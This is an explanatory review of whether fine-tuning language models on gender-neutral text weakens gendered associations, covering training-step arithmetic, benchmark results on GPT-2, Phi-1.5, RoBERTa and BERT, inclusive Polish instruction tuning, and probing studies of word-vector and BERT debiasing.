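Neutral rewriting changes the words that state a person's gender but leaves other clues, such as occupation. *TaCo* (2023) reports that in the same collection of biographies, guessing a person's gender from occupation alone is right 62% of the time. Replacing "she" with "they" in a nurse's biography also leaves in details of the nurse's work, training and interests, some of which may be more common in biographies of women.

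Names are an even stronger clue. If "He" becomes "They" in the example about Tom, the executive is still called Tom, and a pretrained model already associates that name with men. Bartl and Leavy's noun replacement deliberately left names unchanged. This keeps facts about real people intact, but the corpus can still link male names with male-dominated jobs.

Words without any gender can also remain linked to each other. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of "football" and "business", which may become associated because both often appear near words for men. A rewritten corpus can mention both without any gendered words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also found that swapping names as well as other gendered words roughly halved how strongly stereotypically male and female words clustered. This suggests that names help hold such clusters together, but the evidence is indirect because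 the study used counterfactual methods and an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed representation.

The neutral nouns may themselves be associated more with men than with women. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, studied representations of individual words that another program had learned from more than 630 billion words of web text. They scored the similarity of two words' representations from −1 to 1, with higher scores for words that appear in more similar contexts. "Scientist" and "researcher" score 0.767, while "scientist" and "instead" score 0.036.

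Bailey and colleagues found that 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", were closer to 36 words for men than to 38 words for women. The average difference in similarity was only 0.017, but this was nearly half a standard deviation (0.465), which is conventionally a medium-sized effect. A list of 538 personality words, such as "extroverted", was also closer to the words for men, but the effect was smaller (0.286).

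The old habit of using "he" for anyone does not seem to explain the result, because the pattern remained when Bailey and colleagues removed such words from their lists. Words for men were also not significantly more frequent than words for women in the text. The researchers found the same pattern in a different set of word representations and in a collection of medical texts.

This evidence is also only indirect for gender-neutral fine-tuning, because the study covered general words for people rather than job titles and did not test large language models. But those models learn from similar web text, so they may well learn the same association with men. If they do, replacing "chairman" with "chairperson" would swap an openly male word for one whose male association is less visible.

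### What one training step does

Even if the corpus contains no evidence about the gender of managers, training on it can still weaken the association. The reason lies in how training adjusts the model's scores. The usual measure of a model's error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the target, the word that actually came next. In terms of the model's scores, this is:

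loss = −(score of the target) + ln(sum of *e*^score over all words)

The program then calculates a gradient for each score, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that score rose. The second term contributes the word's own probability to its gradient. The first term contributes −1, but only for the target. The result is simple:

gradient = probability of the word − target value

The target value is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all others. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) starts from this gradient to analyse how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. Training moves every score against its gradient, so the score of the word that came next goes up and all the others go down. *SoFT* (2026) points out that the gradient on that word's score is as large as all the other gradients combined.

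In the earlier invented example, the model before fine-tuning continues "The manager said that" with "he", "she" or "they" at probabilities of 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The rewritten corpus has "they" in this position. For illustration, the table shows a single training step of size 1, which is much larger than a real one.

| | "he" | "she" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
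| Target value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.90 |
| Change in score | −0.72 | −0.18 | +0.90 |
| Probability after | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Before the step, "he" was four times as likely as "she". Afterwards, it was 2.3 times as likely. Both pronouns were wrong, but the model had given "he" more probability, so training lowered its score more. The log-odds fell from 1.39 to 0.85, a drop of 0.54, which equals the difference between the two pronouns' original probabilities. The association weakened even though the training included no sentences about a female manager.

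Counterfactual augmentation would have the same effect on the ratio in the first step. Its target values would average 0.5 for "he" and 0.5 for "she", and because they are equal, they cancel out when one score is compared with the other. Only later do the two methods diverge. Repeating the calculation gives these ratios of "he" to "she":

| Steps | Neutral rewriting | Counterfactual augmentation |
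|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With neutral rewriting, the ratio of "he" to "she" evens out more slowly as "they" becomes more likely. By the tenth step, "they" has a probability of 0.93, so "he" and "she" are both rare, the difference between their probabilities is tiny, and training hardly changes their ratio. With augmentation, "he" and "she" both stay common, and the correction continues until they are equally likely. So even under these favourable assumptions, a model trained on neutral rewrites could write "they" almost every time and still give "he" a higher probability than "she" when those are the only two options.

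### Why the association may survive

The calculation assumes that training can adjust the three scores separately for this one phrase. In a real model, the same parameters produce the scores for every text, so training on sentences about managers also affects other sentences. The model computes a word's score by comparing the representation of the text so far with a list of numbers for that word. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) shows that the update to this list is the gradient multiplied by the representation of the text. The update therefore has the most effect on texts with similar representations. Huang and colleagues describe the same dependence on similarity for the model's parameters as a whole. Training on sentences about managers may therefore affect sentences about directors, but have much less effect on a German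 translation or a letter of reference.

Other parameters affect a word's score in the same way whatever the text is about. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) identifies such parameters in the last stage of BERT and GPT-2, where they make common words more likely and rare words less likely. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on summaries of machine-learning papers, the correlation between these parameters and the word frequencies of the new text rose from 0.38 to 0.62. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons in GPT-2 and other models that also move predictions towards or away from general word frequencies.

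A model could use this kind of mechanism to adapt to a gender-neutral corpus. "They" is much more common there than in ordinary text, so raising its score everywhere would reduce the loss in many sentences at once. Suppose the invented model raised "they" from 0.10 to 0.33 in this way alone. "He" and "she" would split the remaining probability as before, with 0.54 for "he" and 0.13 for "she". "They" would be as likely as after the single training step in the table above, but "he" would still be four times as likely as "she".

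It is uncertain how much such general settings contribute to the predictions of current models. Removing the one Kobayashi and colleagues studied pushed the predictions of the smallest GPT-2 far from normal word frequencies but made little difference in the largest. But other parts of a large model may have the same effect.

A general change could also affect "he" more than "she". Sun and colleagues noticed that about 70% of their gendered sentences from Wikipedia were about men. A model would predict "he" more often than "she" in such text, so training on the neutral version would lower the probability of "he" more on average. Suppose this reduced the log-odds of "he" to "she" by 0.54 after every occupation. The ratio for managers would fall from 4 to 2.3, as in the successful case. But if "she" had been four times as likely as "he" after "The nurse said that", it would become almost seven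 times as likely. The model would be less likely to write "he" in general, but the difference in log-odds between managers and nurses would not change.

These figures are illustrations, and real fine-tuning probably combines these effects. Mathematically, training on neutral text could weaken an association, but it could also teach a model to use "they" while leaving the association intact. Only experiments can show which effect dominates in a given model, and they need to include occupations that lean towards women as well as those that lean towards men.

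## What changed when models were fine-tuned on gender-neutral text?

Fine-tuning on gender-neutral text easily changes a model's wording, but the few experiments that measured gendered associations produced mixed results. In the main experiment, three models improved on one well-known test of stereotyping and mostly got worse on another. A later study of one of these models found that it preferred "they" even for a "sportswoman", but still tended to continue sentences about groups such as "athletes" with "men". All the direct evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards.

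### The main experiment

Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, both from 2019, and Microsoft's Phi-1.5 from 2023. GPT-2 and Phi-1.5 predict the next word of a text, while RoBERTa fills gaps in a sentence using the words on both sides. The two largest models, GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, have 1.5 billion parameters each, while Llama 3.1 405B has 270 times as many.

The researchers fine-tuned each of three models separately on two versions of a 514,000-token corpus, nearly half of which came from news sites. One version had gender-neutral nouns only, and the other had gender-neutral pronouns as well. Training on each version lasted either one epoch (a single pass through the text) or three, which produced four variants of each model, or twelve in all. The researchers compared these variants with the three original models on three benchmarks.

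CrowS-Pairs is a collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, and 262 of the pairs are about gender. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype better than the other, as with "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men know how to drive". The researchers calculated the probability the model gave to the gendered words in each sentence. The score is the percentage of pairs in which that probability was higher for the more stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no overall tendency either way.

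RedditBias contains 253 pairs of sentences, based on Reddit posts, that differ in gender, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning" and the same sentence with "dad". It measures each sentence's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. A statistical test then compares the perplexities of the two sets of sentences. The result, *t*, is 0 if there is no average difference and negative if the model tends to assign higher probability to the stereotypical sentences. Values below about −2 or above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

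HONEST measures how often a model completes sentences such as "the sister should work as a" with text containing a word from a list of hurtful terms, so the ideal score is 0. A model that made every sister a nurse and every brother an engineer would score 0, so HONEST is a poor measure of gendered associations with occupations.

The table shows each model's original score and the range across its four fine-tuned variants. The HONEST figures are for sentences about men and women.

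| | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | RedditBias before | RedditBias after | HONEST before | HONEST after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 | 54.20 to 54.96 | −1.28 | −2.01 to −0.77 | 0.140 | 0.101 to 0.124 |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.73 | 50.76 to 51.91 | −1.83 | −2.72 to −2.06 | 0.079 | 0.084 to 0.123 |
| RoBERTa | 60.15 | 49.04 to 56.32 | −0.50 | −2.62 to 0.22 | 0.035 | 0.012 to 0.044 |

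All twelve fine-tuned variants scored closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs than the original models did, but ten of them scored worse on RedditBias. None of the original models had a statistically significant gender bias on RedditBias, but six of the variants did, including all four versions of Phi-1.5.

Results on HONEST, which measures hurtful completions, depended on the model. GPT-2 produced fewer hurtful completions in every variant, and Phi-1.5 produced more. RoBERTa got slightly worse after one epoch and better after three. On the 235 RedditBias pairs about sexual orientation and gender identity, GPT-2 improved in all four variants, while Phi-1.5 got worse in all four.

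Bartl and Leavy conclude that fine-tuning reduced stereotyping overall, though they acknowledge that RedditBias scores did not improve for every model and that bias measures often give conflicting results. They base their conclusion mainly on CrowS-Pairs. From RedditBias alone, one would naturally conclude that fine-tuning usually made stereotyping slightly worse.

They write that a negative RedditBias value means higher perplexity for the sentences about women. This is probably a mistake, because a model that associates women with cleaning should give the sentence about "mom" a lower perplexity. If the description were accurate, a negative value would indicate the opposite of stereotyping, and the apparent deterioration would be an improvement.

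### How much the CrowS-Pairs scores show

The improvements on CrowS-Pairs come from a small number of sentence pairs. Compared with the original model, the lowest-scoring variant preferred the stereotypical sentence in 7 fewer of the 262 pairs for GPT-2, 13 fewer for Phi-1.5 and 29 fewer for RoBERTa. Bartl and Leavy report one score for each variant and do not indicate how much it would change if they repeated the training. GPT-2's drop could easily be chance. RoBERTa's drop is less likely to be chance, although the scores of its four variants differed by up to 7 percentage points.

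The overall score also combines two kinds of pair. In some, the sentence about a disadvantaged group (usually women, in the gender pairs) fits a stereotype, as in the driving example. In others, the sentence about women defies a stereotype, so the sentence about men is the more stereotypical one. An invented example is "She repaired the engine" and "He repaired the engine". A model that preferred female words would look biased on the driving pair and unbiased on the engine pair.

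Bartl and Leavy report the two kinds separately, so readers can work out how often each model preferred the sentence about the disadvantaged group. The "after" rows are for each model's variant with the lowest overall score.

| | Sentence fits a stereotype | Sentence defies a stereotype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before | 53% | 38% | 16 points |
| GPT-2 after | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
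| Phi-1.5 before | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Phi-1.5 after | 55% | 56% | −1 point |
| RoBERTa before | 72% | 58% | 14 points |
| RoBERTa after | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

If a model has no stereotypes, it should choose the sentence about women equally often in both columns. The difference between the columns is a better sign of stereotyping than either column alone, and it moved toward zero for all three models. This is the best evidence in the experiment that fine-tuning can weaken an association. But the experiment used only about 160 pairs of one kind and 100 of the other, so differences of several points can arise by chance.

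GPT-2 also became more likely to choose the sentences about women in both columns. Fine-tuning may therefore have made male words less probable whatever the sentence was about. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's difference also shrank.

A 2021 audit by Blodgett and colleagues, cited by Bartl and Leavy, found other faults in CrowS-Pairs, including sentences that do not express a clear stereotype and pairs that differ in more than the group they mention. The driving example has the second fault, because one sentence is about being unable to drive and the other is about being able to. A model might prefer one of them for reasons unrelated to gender.

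The score also doesn't reflect the size of each preference. A model that assigns the stereotypical sentence a 1% higher probability gets the same result for that pair as one that assigns it a probability a hundred times higher. Fine-tuning could therefore greatly weaken an association without changing the score, or change the score by reversing slight preferences in a few pairs. This may be one reason CrowS-Pairs and RedditBias give conflicting results, since RedditBias does account for the size of the differences.

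### Training on a handful of examples

An earlier experiment used far less text. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, on 10, 50 or 100 passages. They mostly chose passages where BERT's predictions most strongly favoured one gender, then changed the gendered words in one of several ways. One method used neutral words, such as "they" for "he" and "schoolkid" for "schoolgirl". Another used phrases that mention both genders, such as "he or she" for "he" and "either girl or boy" for "boy". They trained BERT only to predict the changed words.

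Thakur and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs and a second benchmark, StereoSet, which counts how often a model prefers a stereotypical word to one that goes against the stereotype. The ideal is again 50. StereoSet also measures how often the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one, with an ideal of 100. These are the results for passages from Wikipedia:

| Training of BERT | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet stereotypes | StereoSet language ability |
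|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 60.3 | 84.2 |
| Neutral words, 10 passages | 55.5 | 60.3 | 84.0 |
| Neutral words, 100 passages | 56.5 | 60.8 | 83.6 |
| Both genders, 10 passages | 54.6 | 59.4 | 80.3 |
| Both genders, 100 passages | 54.5 | 58.0 | 78.7 |
| Counterfactual augmentation, 100 passages | 56.1 | 60.0 | 83.5 |

Neutral words made almost no difference. The CrowS-Pairs score fell by less than 2 points, and by less with 100 passages than with 10. The StereoSet score did not fall at all. When Thakur and colleagues ran the training with the phrases three times, the standard deviation of the CrowS-Pairs scores was mostly between 1 and 3 points, so the small drop with neutral words could be noise.

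Fine-tuning on text that mentions both genders worked better, although it reduced the model's language ability. This fits how training changes probabilities, since "he or she", unlike "they", makes both gendered pronouns correct answers. The improvement is small, and part of it may be a side effect of the reduced language ability, because a model that is worse at telling sensible words from senseless ones also tends to choose more randomly between stereotypical and other words.

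Thakur and colleagues illustrate the effect of the phrases with three sentences, and in all three the fine-tuned model replaced a female word with a male one. For example, it changed the subject of a sentence about someone "very caring and kind" from "she" to "he". Three sentences are little evidence, but a model that consistently chose "he" would not be neutral either. A neutral model would give the two words about equal probability, and the examples don't show whether this one does, because they include only its top choice.

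The crudest method in the study achieved a good but misleading score. It replaced every gendered word, including "he", "she" and "boy", with "person". After training on 100 examples from StereoSet, BERT scored 50.6 on CrowS-Pairs, which was close to the ideal of 50 and the lowest score of any method. That score averaged 43.6 for the pairs in which the sentence about women usually fits a stereotype and 61.5 for those in which it defies one. The model preferred the sentence about the advantaged group, usually men, in a majority of both kinds of pair, but these preferences moved the score in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

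### The missing comparison

Bartl and Leavy's table of results includes no model trained on the same text with its original, gendered wording. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of neutral wording from the effect of further training on half a million tokens of mostly edited prose. News reports and encyclopedia articles, for instance, contain fewer insults than much of the web, so training on them could reduce hurtful completions even if words like "spokesman" were not changed to "spokesperson".

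The two versions of the corpus differ only in their pronouns, so comparing them shows the effect of rewriting every "he" and "she". For GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, the rewriting changed the CrowS-Pairs result by at most one pair out of 262. The improvement may have come from the neutral nouns, which both versions share, or from the additional training.

For RoBERTa, the version of the text did matter, but not consistently. After one epoch, the model scored 50.19 when fine-tuned on the version with only the nouns replaced and 56.32 on the version with rewritten pronouns. After three epochs, the order reversed, with scores of 52.87 and 49.04. This reversal suggests that much of the variation in RoBERTa's results may come from chance or details of the training.

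Bartl and Leavy did make the missing comparison with a much simpler kind of model, which gives each word a single fixed representation. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, they trained one such model on about 250 million tokens of ordinary text and another on a gender-neutral version of the same text. Both started from scratch, so neither had associations left over from earlier training. This makes the effect of neutral wording much clearer, but it is indirect evidence about fine-tuning language models.

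They then measured how much closer one set of words was to male words, and another set to female words. Neutral text lowered all five gender scores:

| Association | Original text | Neutral text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names with career and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | −17% |
| Stereotypically male and female professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | −22% |
| Computer science and childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | −15% |
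| Maths and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | −12% |
| Science and arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | −5% |

Some of this decline may have nothing to do with gender. The associations of flowers and musical instruments with pleasantness, which are unrelated to gender, also fell, by 7% and 5% respectively. When Bartl and Leavy adjusted the gender scores for how much individual words varied, only the score for computer science and childcare fell clearly. Those for careers and professions barely changed, and those for maths and science rose. A classifier could still separate stereotypically male from stereotypically female words almost perfectly.

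Even a model trained without the words "he" and "she" can learn much of the association between professions and gender from other clues in ordinary text. Fine-tuning is a weaker intervention than training without these words from the start, because the model has already learned the association and is then exposed to a much smaller amount of neutral text.

### "They" for everyone, but still "men"

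A year later, *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) retested GPT-2 after three epochs of fine-tuning on the corpus with neutral nouns and pronouns. This variant had GPT-2's best CrowS-Pairs score, 54.20. The paper adapted its method from a French study of how human readers connect a noun in one sentence with a noun in the next.

The researchers gave the model pairs of sentences about the same people. In one plural example, the first sentence was about "sportsmen", "sportswomen" or "athletes" who "were waiting on the steps". The second began "It was obvious that some of the", and the researchers measured the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. In the singular version, the first sentence was about one "sportsman", "sportswoman" or "athlete", and the possible next words were "he", "she" and "they". The researchers used 34 sets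 of plural nouns and 37 sets of singular ones, with 44 pairs of sentences for each.

In the singular version, "they" became much more likely than "he" or "she" in all cases, even after nouns that state the person's gender, such as "the sportswoman". The model's wording had become neutral, but it failed to use the gender information in the noun. Bartl and colleagues suggest replacing fewer of the pronouns in the training text.

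Fine-tuning would produce this result if it raised the score of "they" regardless of the text. The result does not show whether the model still associates particular roles with men, because Bartl and colleagues do not report the ratio of "he" to "she" after neutral nouns.

The plural version is a better test of the model's gendered associations because "they" is not a possible answer. After masculine and feminine nouns, the fine-tuned model, much like other models, usually continued with the matching word. But after neutral nouns such as "athletes", the most likely continuation was "men", ahead of "people" and "women". The researchers had expected fine-tuning to make "people" more likely and to bring "men" and "women" closer together.

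The original GPT-2 apparently did better. Bartl and colleagues report a similar pattern in all the English models without neutral fine-tuning, with "people" the most likely continuation after neutral nouns and "men" second. If that holds for GPT-2, fine-tuning on neutral text moved "men" from second place to first. Unfamiliar words don't explain this result, because many of the nouns in the test came from the same catalogue used to make the training text.

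Bartl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible causes. Readers can use the published figures to calculate, for both versions of GPT-2, how much of the variation in the log-probabilities depended on the second word alone (such as "men" or "they") and how much on the match between that word and the gender of the noun before it.

| Share of variation explained by | Plural, original | Plural, fine-tuned | Singular, original | Singular, fine-tuned |
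|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second word alone | 6% | 28% | 27% | 68% |
| Its match with the noun's gender | 29% | 16% | 44% | 21% |

In both versions of the test, fine-tuning made the model rely less on the gender stated in the text and more on a fixed preference for certain words. In the singular version, it preferred "they". In the plural version, it is unclear from the percentages which word gained, but the result was not more balanced, since the model preferred "men" after neutral nouns.

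This is the strongest direct evidence that an association with men can survive neutral fine-tuning. But it concerns one small model, and mostly a general tendency to treat unspecified people as men rather than differences between occupations. Again, there was no GPT-2 trained on the same text with gendered wording for comparison, so something other than the neutral wording may have moved "men" into first place.

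### Neutral nouns in models without neutral training

Bartl and colleagues also ran the test on larger models that had received no gender-neutral training, the largest being Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The results are indirect evidence about the effects of fine-tuning, but they show how such models treat neutral nouns without it.

After neutral plural nouns, Qwen-2.5 gave "people" the highest probability, but "men" was about three times as likely as "women" (a log-odds difference of 1.1). Even after feminine nouns such as "sportswomen", "men" was more likely than "people". Three sizes of another model, OLMo, produced similar results, and the smallest gave masculine words higher probabilities than the other two did.

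In the singular version, Qwen-2.5 assigned the highest probability to "he" after neutral nouns, followed by "she" and then "they". On average, "they" was only about 0.12 times as likely as "he", making "he" almost nine times as likely. The paper describes this as an "88% higher probability" for the masculine pronoun, an error that remains in the version Bartl and colleagues published in August 2025. The probability of "they" was actually 88% lower than that of "he", a much larger gap than the paper's wording suggests.

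A model that rarely uses "they" for one person will misrepresent people who use that pronoun, as well as people whose gender the text leaves open. The GPT-2 result shows that neutral fine-tuning can fix this problem, though it can also make the model overuse "they". Using "they" more often would not affect the separate three-to-one preference for "men" over "women".

The researchers also tested a German version of Mistral 7B. German has masculine and feminine forms for most professions, such as "Akademiker" and "Akademikerinnen" (academics), and writers use several inclusive forms that combine them, such as "Akademiker*innen". The model rated "Männer" (men) as more likely than "Frauen" (women) or "Personen" (persons) after each of the eight forms tested, including the purely feminine one. Which of these three words followed the noun explained 31% of the variation by itself, and the match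 between that word and the noun explained only 3%. For Qwen-2.5 in the English plural test, the shares were 2% and 19%.

The inclusive forms still helped somewhat, raising the probabilities of both "Frauen" and "Personen" compared with the masculine form. The asterisk form raised the probability of "Frauen" the most, possibly because it contains the feminine ending "-innen", although other inclusive forms contain it too.

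The German test may exaggerate the bias, because its sentences are not exact equivalents of the English ones. In an example from Bartl and colleagues, the English phrase "some of the men" refers back to people already mentioned, but the German phrase "einige Männer" ("some men") could just as well introduce new people. A model that continues a sentence about female vets with "einige Männer" is therefore not necessarily treating the vets as men. The test also does not correct for how common "Männer" is in German text.

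The models looked less biased in the continuations they wrote than in their probabilities, which leaned masculine. Human annotators judged that 396 of 630 English continuations referred back to the people in the first sentence, and these nearly always kept the gender of the original noun, including neutral gender. In a smaller German test of 160 examples, continuations after inclusive forms were also mostly neutral, but many just repeated the phrase from the first sentence. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the German model was relying on repetition rather than interpreting the forms as neutral.

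### Larger models

No known study has measured gendered associations in a larger model after fine-tuning it on gender-neutral text. Marion Bartl's doctoral thesis, *Gender-Inclusive Language in Bias Measurement and Mitigation for Large Language Models* (2025), draws on the same line of research and describes neutral training text as a promising way to reduce stereotyping. That description reasonably fits the CrowS-Pairs results, but the plural test of GPT-2 is evidence against it.

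There is evidence that larger models can learn gender-inclusive wording. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to write gender-inclusive Polish. Polish traditionally uses masculine nouns for mixed groups and often for women too. Unlike the neutral text in the English experiments, the inclusive text usually mentions both genders, as in "prawnik" and "prawniczka" for a male and a female lawyer. Such pairs made up nearly 78% of the changes, and the rest were neutral or feminine expressions.

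The training set for proofreading had about 23,500 examples, each with an instruction, a conventional text and an inclusive version written by hand. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never made the required changes correctly, even with a few examples in the prompt. Afterwards, the best model, the Polish Bielik-11B, made 65% of the required changes, and 73% of the changes it made were correct. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.6% to 55.7%.

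Detailed instructions on inclusive language improved the original models a little but made the fine-tuned Bielik-11B worse. Wróblewska and Żuk think the fine-tuned model had already learned the desired behaviour, so the instructions were largely redundant. Translation from English into inclusive Polish was harder. When the reference translations were written by people, the original model with a few examples in its prompt matched them better than any of the fine-tuned versions did, although closeness to a reference often doesn't show whether a translation is inclusive.

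These results concern wording only. The models learned to edit or translate text when a user asked them to, which is different from writing inclusively by default. Wróblewska and Żuk did not test whether Bielik-11B still associated lawyers with men when the text didn't indicate gender. Because the inclusive text mentions women explicitly, it might weaken that association more than neutral text would. In BERT, the phrases with both genders did so slightly.

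## Do the model's internal representations change?

Debiasing can improve a model's benchmark scores while leaving gender almost as easy to read from its representations as before. In an experiment on BERT-large, using counterfactual data during pretraining nearly halved a measure of how easily gender could be read. The same method lowered the measure by only about an eighth when applied after pretraining, at the stage where fine-tuning takes place. No known study has probed a language model before and after fine-tuning on a gender-neutral corpus, so the evidence is indirect. It is also easy to misread, because a model can encode a person's gender without encoding a stereotype, and any stereotype it does encode may not affect its output.

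### Removing gender from word vectors

The first attempts to remove gender from representations worked on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older models used to represent words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-number vectors that a program had learned from Google News. Adding and subtracting such vectors can solve analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The same arithmetic turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker" and "doctor" into "nurse".

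To correct this, the researchers looked for the part of the vectors that carries gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The differences had one main direction in common, the gender direction *g*. The product *w* · *g* measures how far the vector *w* of a word extends in that direction. For every word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted this part and rescaled what remained to a length of 1:

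remainder = *w* − (*w* · *g*) × *g*

new *w* = remainder ÷ length of remainder

A further step made each neutral word equally close to both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". The method worked well by its own standard. US crowdworkers judged 19% of the 150 strongest "she"–"he" analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% afterward. After debiasing, the "she" counterpart of "doctor" was "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word meaning changed by less than half a point.

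Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed indirect bias, in which gender associations affect the similarity between two neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball". They called such changes promising but had no reliable way to measure how much indirect bias remained.

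*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that much of the gender information in word vectors could still be recovered after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards men in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and had a clustering program sort their debiased vectors into two groups without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words to predict which way each word had originally leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. They ran both tests on Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and on one by Zhao and colleagues, which concentrates gender in a single number in each vector during training so that users can leave that number out.

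| | Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender, without debiasing | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clusters match gender, with debiasing | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier correct, without debiasing | 98.25% | 98.65% |
| Classifier correct, with debiasing | 88.88% | 96.53% |

The reason is that most words stay about as similar to each other as they were. Suppose vectors had only three numbers, the first representing gender, and that "nurse" was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results gives their similarity, 0.87. Removing the first number and rescaling turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.80. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still has the same neighbours. In the real vectors, these included "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".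 A program trained to give applicants lower scores for one of these words could easily do the same for the others.

The clusters probably overstate how much gender association remained, because words also group by topic. The strongest female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the strongest male ones "rookie" and "training camp". Sports terms would cluster even if women and men played sport equally often. The results for professions are more relevant here. The correlation between a profession's gender lean and the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours was 0.747 in the original vectors and still 0.606 after Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing.

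### Measuring how easily gender can be read

Newer models give a word a different representation in every sentence and at every layer, so researchers cannot inspect one vector per word. They instead train a probe on the representations that the unchanged model produces for a set of texts.

A probe's high accuracy does not prove that the model's representations contain the property it predicts. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained one probe to predict parts of speech from the lowest layer of a language model, and another to predict labels that a program had drawn at random for each word. The first probe was right for 93.7% of its labels and the second for 96.3%, although the second could only have memorised them.

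Their alternative, compression, also counts how much effort the probe needs. Imagine a sender who knows the gender of the person in each biography, and a receiver who has only the model's representations of the biographies. The sender has to transmit the genders in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender transmits the labels for a small first portion of the biographies at one bit each, the cost of choosing between two equally likely options.
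2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next, larger portion. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so confident, correct predictions are cheap.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until no labels remain.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first portion was 0.1% of the data and the later ones brought the total to 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 50% and 100%. Adding up the bits gives the online code length. The uniform code, which uses no probe, costs one bit per label throughout when there are two options. Compression is the ratio of the two:

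compression = uniform code length ÷ online code length

The following invented example has 1,000 biographies and only four portions.

| Biographies | Probe trained on | Probability of the right gender | Bits per label | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 46 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 37 |

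The online code takes 215 bits and the uniform code 1,000, so the compression is 4.7. A probe that never did better than guessing would score 1. A probe that needed 500 biographies to reach the same final accuracy would score lower than this one, because more of its labels would have taken many bits to send. The measure also distinguishes random labels from real ones. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000.

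### What debiasing did to BERT and RoBERTa

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) applied this measure to 396,347 online biographies from the Bias in Bios collection, which labels each person by gender and by one of 28 occupations. The paper inverts the ratio in its written definition, but its scores, such as 23.08, only make sense with the usual one. In every model examined, gender was easiest to read from the final layer, which the model's predictions directly depend on.

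They then tested twelve debiased versions of BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. Some used counterfactual data to train either the whole model or small modules added to it. Others used more dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Others mathematically removed gender-related components from the representations. For BERT-large, the researchers could compare using counterfactual data during pretraining with using it in additional training afterwards.

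| BERT-large | Compression, final layer | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet (ideal 100) | DiFair (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| Counterfactual data during pretraining | 11.98 | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| Counterfactual data afterwards | 20.34 | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

The StereoSet score here combines a lack of stereotyping with language ability, so its ideal is 100 instead of 50. On DiFair, the two debiased models score almost the same, and both score far better than the original, but their internal representations differ greatly. The later training produced almost all of the benchmark improvement, with little change in how easily a probe could detect gender.

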